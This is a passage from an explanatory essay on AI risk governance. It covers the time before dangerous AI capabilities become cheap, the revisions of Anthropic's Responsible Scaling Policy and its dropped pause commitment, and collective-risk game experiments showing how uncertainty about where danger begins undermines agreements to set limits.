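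The length of a buffer depends on how quickly the cost falls:

buffer in years = ln(first cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose that the first model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train and that criminals could afford $1 million. The buffer before criminals could train their own lasts about 4.2 years if the cost falls to a third each year, and two years if it falls to a tenth. A defence that takes three years to build would be ready in time in the first case and a year late in the second. If the developer published the weights, or a thief stole them, there would be no buffer.

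The idea works only if someone prepares while the buffer lasts. Before a model that can help with biological weapons becomes cheap, for example, governments could stockpile protective equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures would also help against natural epidemics and attackers who don't use AI, so they are easier to justify while the size of the danger is uncertain.

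Some harms occur too quickly for even a very fast response to prevent them. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, far faster than for any previous disease. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused at least 3 million extra deaths by the end of the year. A deadlier virus could do far more damage in the same eleven months.

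Both arguments also depend on a delay between invention and wide use, but some dangers arise before wide use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a developer's own tests, so the pace of customer adoption offered no protection. Resilience is best suited to dangers that start small and come from many sources, such as fraud and routine cybercrime. Where people might not recover from the first disaster, restrictions are needed to contain the danger while they build defences.

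### Anthropic's revised commitments

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's safety policy was about how correctable a promise should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it could not implement them.

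The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover another developer passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, and if it did, it would press the US government to act.

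The third version, of February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It divided the old requirements into measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did, and recommendations for the whole industry that it would not promise to follow alone. The existing ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers became a recommendation. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

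#### The case for flexibility

Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He thought the old policy had worked well where its goal was demanding but achievable. For example, the pressure to meet ASL-3 had produced much better defences against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, because people across the company knew they had to deliver them.

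The higher levels, by contrast, seemed to require protection against the most capable state hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without slowing the company drastically, perhaps for years. He believed that if Anthropic stopped alone while the evidence of danger was unclear, it would look like a false alarm and encourage rivals. Staff also knew that finding a model dangerous could halt the business, which put pressure on them to conclude that models were below the thresholds. Karnofsky did not think their decisions had been unreasonable, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

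Smaller problems in the policy's first year support part of his case. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, because staff had used the time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months because it had found that frequent deadlines left too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. Collingridge had this kind of ordinary correction in mind. Dropping a promise to pause is a much larger change, and the success of a small correction doesn't justify it.

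#### The case for binding commitments

Critics replied that a promise is useful mainly when keeping it has become inconvenient. They argued that if people can change a rule once it starts to restrain them, they will pause only if they want to. Some critics said that Anthropic's employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had taken jobs or withheld criticism partly for that reason. They thought Anthropic should have stated prominently from the start that the promise depended on rivals. Several still agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that it was better to admit this early.

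A revisable promise can still have some force, because breaking it is embarrassing. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion a month, and breaking its word would cost $3 billion in lost trust. The promise should then hold for a pause of up to about three months, but not for one that might last years. Karnofsky thought much of the old policy's force came from the friction and embarrassment of missing a public goal. The critics worry that each revision without serious consequences makes the next one easier, both at Anthropic and at companies that copied its policy.

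Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first viewed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause negatively, but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they expect the decision to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, partly because a report acknowledging the danger while defending the release would alarm the public less than a pause. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as promising to keep a minimum number of safety staff or to get the board's approval before releasing a model above a certain capability.

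#### What remains of the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still contains two promises to delay, both for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

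Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and it was the main reason for the revision. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, sometimes tightening it and sometimes loosening it. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it began requiring that at least 200 staff receive the full reports, rather than everyone with regular clearance. It also decided that a model would not cross the threshold for automated research if AI sped up the work but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady.

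The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version with a list of changes, but can do so as late as the day it takes effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments receive proposals six months before they vote, after experts have reviewed the evidence, and no single government can exempt itself from the result.

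A company could copy part of that procedure and still be able to correct its mistakes. It could tighten a safeguard at once, but loosen one only after waiting out a notice period, publishing its reasons and getting the agreement of someone outside the company. The delay would do little harm if the rule was slightly wrong. Even if the rule was badly wrong, a few months of unnecessary caution would usually be easier to repair than a premature release, although those months would seriously hurt a company in a close race.

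## Agreeing on limits when nobody knows the threshold

A company or country that holds back alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival, so lasting restraint usually requires an agreement. No higher authority can force states to keep one, and whether they do so voluntarily depends partly on how precisely they know where the danger begins.

### Why a known threshold deters cheating

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Barrett (2013) argues that "nature herself enforces" an agreement if everyone knows where the threshold is and a catastrophe would cost far more than avoiding it. A party that cheated would bring disaster on everyone, including itself. Barrett writes mainly about the climate but thinks similar reasoning applies to space debris, antibiotic resistance and fisheries.

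His first example is an experiment that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players receive €40 each and pay into a common account over ten rounds. If the account reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, each player has a 90% chance of losing the rest.

Each player keeps €20 if everyone pays €20, but ends up with €4 on average if nobody pays. In either case, no player gains by switching alone. When the other five pay €100 between them, the sixth player's €20 decides the outcome, and when the others pay nothing, one player's money is wasted. Economists call this a *coordination game*, because the players only have to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

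Only five of the ten groups in the experiment reached €120. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the players couldn't communicate, and he shows that a treaty among all six players would hold. If one player left, the other five would do best to cut their total payment to €84, because the outsider would then find it just worthwhile to pay the missing €36. The outsider would keep €4, instead of €20 under the treaty, so nobody gains by leaving.

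### How uncertainty restores the incentive to cheat

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) uses a game to show how uncertainty about the threshold affects collective action. Each of ten players has €11 and can buy up to 20 chips, which represent cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip pays 5 cents to each player, whoever bought it. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, each player loses €15.

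Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and each of the other players has bought 15 chips. A player who buys one €1 chip too few saves 95 cents, since the chip would have paid back 5 cents, but loses €15.

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160, so the group needs 160 chips to be safe. If one player buys one chip too few and the others buy their share, the chance of catastrophe rises by only 5 percentage points. The added risk costs the player 75 cents on average, but skipping the chip saves 95 cents, so the player comes out 20 cents ahead. Each of the other nine is 80 cents worse off.

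Every player has the same incentive to leave out all the €1 chips. If they all do so, the total falls below 140, which is too low for the cheap chips to prevent the catastrophe, and the only stable outcome is that nobody buys any chips. Each player then ends up €4 in debt, whereas buying 16 chips each would have left everyone with €12. The coordination game has become a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which players acting in their own interest reach a result they would all rather avoid.

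If the range of possible thresholds is W chips wide, each missing chip raises a player's expected loss by 15/W euros. Buying that chip is worthwhile if this is more than 95 cents, so cooperation can be stable only if W is less than about 15.8.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had already tested the game with a known threshold and with one that lay somewhere between 100 and 200. The 2014 paper added three narrower ranges. Across the five versions, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

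| Possible thresholds | Expected cost to a player of leaving out a €1 chip | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had a chance of 30% to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance |

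Cooperation collapsed when the threshold range widened by five chips on each side, from 145–155 to 140–160. The least cooperative group in the narrower version bought 148 chips, while the most cooperative group in the wider one bought 139. The students were less selfish than the theory predicts, because they still bought some chips when buying none would have earned them more, but they bought too few to reach the threshold.

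Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with only 18% when the range was widest. Students in the widest-range version proposed the highest targets, 166 chips on average, and pledged nearly 16 each, but bought fewer than eight.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect in the 2012 experiment, as Barrett's theory predicts. If the loss were equally likely to be €10 or €20, a decisive chip would still protect €15 on average for a net cost of 95 cents. Negotiators can therefore set limits even if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they agree on where it begins and that it would be much worse than the cost of avoiding it.

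### How narrow the range has to be

The limit of 15.8 chips applies only to this game. It equals the loss from a catastrophe divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, so a larger loss makes cooperation possible under wider uncertainty. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be 158 chips, and players would have no reason to cheat even with the range from 100 to 200.

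Smaller groups can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold because each player controls a larger share of the total. If the costs and losses stay the same and safety always requires about 15 chips per player, two players can tolerate an error of about 26% on either side of the estimated threshold, ten can tolerate about 5%, and a hundred can tolerate only about 0.5%. By this reasoning, a few companies or governments might keep an agreement that would fail among all the world's countries.

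### Repeated games and early warnings

Real negotiators can watch each other over many years. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) therefore returned to the ten-round game with six players in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, but let the players propose targets. When players knew that the threshold was €120, every group reached it. When the threshold could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, each equally likely, contributions became more erratic.

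The worst results came when the players didn't know the probabilities either. A student in another room, who didn't know what the balls were for, had distributed 52 of them among the possible thresholds, and one ball drawn at the end set the threshold. Groups did better if their members made early, credible commitments. The extra harm from unknown probabilities is less certain than that from an unknown threshold, since *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that other research has found no significant difference.

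Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, calculate that Dannenberg's groups had about a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew only the probabilities. Little of the remaining risk came from a failure to cooperate. Guaranteeing safety would have cost the players everything they had. A group's best plan was to pay in €100, which gave a 46% chance, and the groups paid about €101 on average. Self-interest alone would have led them to pay €40 at most. Seeing what the others paid in each round may have helped them cooperate.

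Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through could rescue a group that had started with a wide range. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university, in ten groups of six for each version:

| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 38% |
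| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but its effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant. Ten groups may have been too few to detect an effect. The warning was also less precise than the range that worked in Magdeburg. It placed the threshold within 10% of the midpoint, while the Magdeburg range of 145 to 155 chips placed it within about 3%.

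Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted a roughly even chance of disaster. Paying $22 each instead of $20 would have eliminated the risk, but only two of the ten groups paid that much.

### From students to governments and companies

The students in Dannenberg's experiment earned about €15 each, including a fee for attending. They all had the same wealth, faced the same loss, and could see what everyone had paid. Governments differ in all these respects. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a computer made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while three others paid nothing, which left those others richer. The richer players went on paying much less unless the group could exchange pledges. Exchanging pledges also greatly improved the group's chances of avoiding the loss.

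The experiments are good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the theory, but poor evidence of how precisely governments need to know a real threshold, because that depends on real costs and losses. Outside the laboratory, cooperation might collapse less suddenly because countries can reward or punish one another in other ways, or the collapse might be worse because they can hide what they are doing.

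Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, include the spread of AI among the problems with this structure. But the games add up everyone's contributions, so one player can make up for another's shortfall. If one AI company could cross a dangerous threshold alone, its rivals' restraint could not compensate, and an agreement would need to include every company capable of crossing it.

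### Narrowing the uncertainty

One way to restore cooperation is to locate the threshold more precisely. Anthropic hoped for something like this when it planned to use evidence that the threshold had been crossed to persuade governments and competitors to act. The experiments suggest that such evidence must be quite precise before it changes what each party wants to do.

Someone also has to pay for the research. Fernández Domingos and colleagues simulated groups whose members could buy exact knowledge of the threshold. Groups succeeded more often when the knowledge cost a tenth as much as contributing to the common effort, but less often when it cost the same as contributing. Knowing the threshold is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, because the player uses the knowledge only to decide whether to contribute.

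Sharing the information allowed cooperation to start at lower levels of risk, but also encouraged players to let others pay for the information. This is a good argument for funding such research jointly and publishing the results. The simulations also included sources that falsely reported that no effort was needed. These sources did the most damage when they had many connections, but cooperation recovered once they were removed.

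People seem willing to use such information. *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) reports an experiment in which the option to buy private clues about the threshold raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Letting players see who had bought clues raised it by another 11. Knowing that a partner is informed may make it easier to trust them to contribute.

Research may still not narrow the range of possible thresholds enough. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about climate thresholds would have to fall almost to zero, and that it never will. Hurlstone and colleagues add that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to stop. People who know the threshold precisely can also be tempted to leave no safety margin. The Magdeburg groups that knew the threshold bought, on average, one chip more than they needed,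 and two of the ten groups fell short.

### Agreeing on an arbitrary line

The parties can instead agree on a limit they can measure, without claiming that the danger begins there. In the chip game, the players could agree to buy 16 chips each. Each player's compliance would be easy to check, even if nobody knew whether the threshold was 142 or 158.

An arbitrary limit doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because exceeding it doesn't by itself cause a disaster. The Magdeburg students could propose any target, but they ignored their own proposals when the range of possible thresholds was wide. They had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge.

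The penalty doesn't always have to be large. When the threshold lies between 140 and 160 and everyone else complies, a player can gain at most €1.20 by cheating, which is 20 cents on each of six expensive chips. A fine slightly above that would make compliance worthwhile if it were certain to be imposed. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have to exceed €8. Better knowledge of the threshold therefore reduces the fine needed to enforce an agreement, even if it isn't precise enough for players to comply without one.

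Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, whose members could penalize countries that stayed outside by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals. This made joining more attractive as more countries joined. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest tariffs on countries that do too little about their emissions. Such threats work only if the members are willing to carry them out, which is doubtful against a powerful country that can retaliate.

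#### Disputes and evasion

The main objection is that an arbitrary line invites dispute and evasion, because a country that finds it too costly can always argue that another number would be just as reasonable. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord cited a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) describe this as the first value for the dangerous threshold that climate negotiators agreed on. But scientists had not shown that danger begins at 2°C, and within a year, at Cancun, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both figures.

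Presenting the line as scientific may have made this problem worse, since new evidence could then discredit the line. The Montreal Protocol had a procedure for revising its cuts, so disputes over the numbers did not have to reopen the whole treaty. For AI, Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber trigger. Companies could check whether a model had completed the simulated attack without first agreeing on how dangerous that made the model.

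Evasion is harder to prevent, because a party can obey the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. If a treaty limited only the computation used to train AI models, a company could stay just below the limit and give its model more computation when people used it. The parties could limit several quantities, but they would then need more inspections and have more to disagree about.
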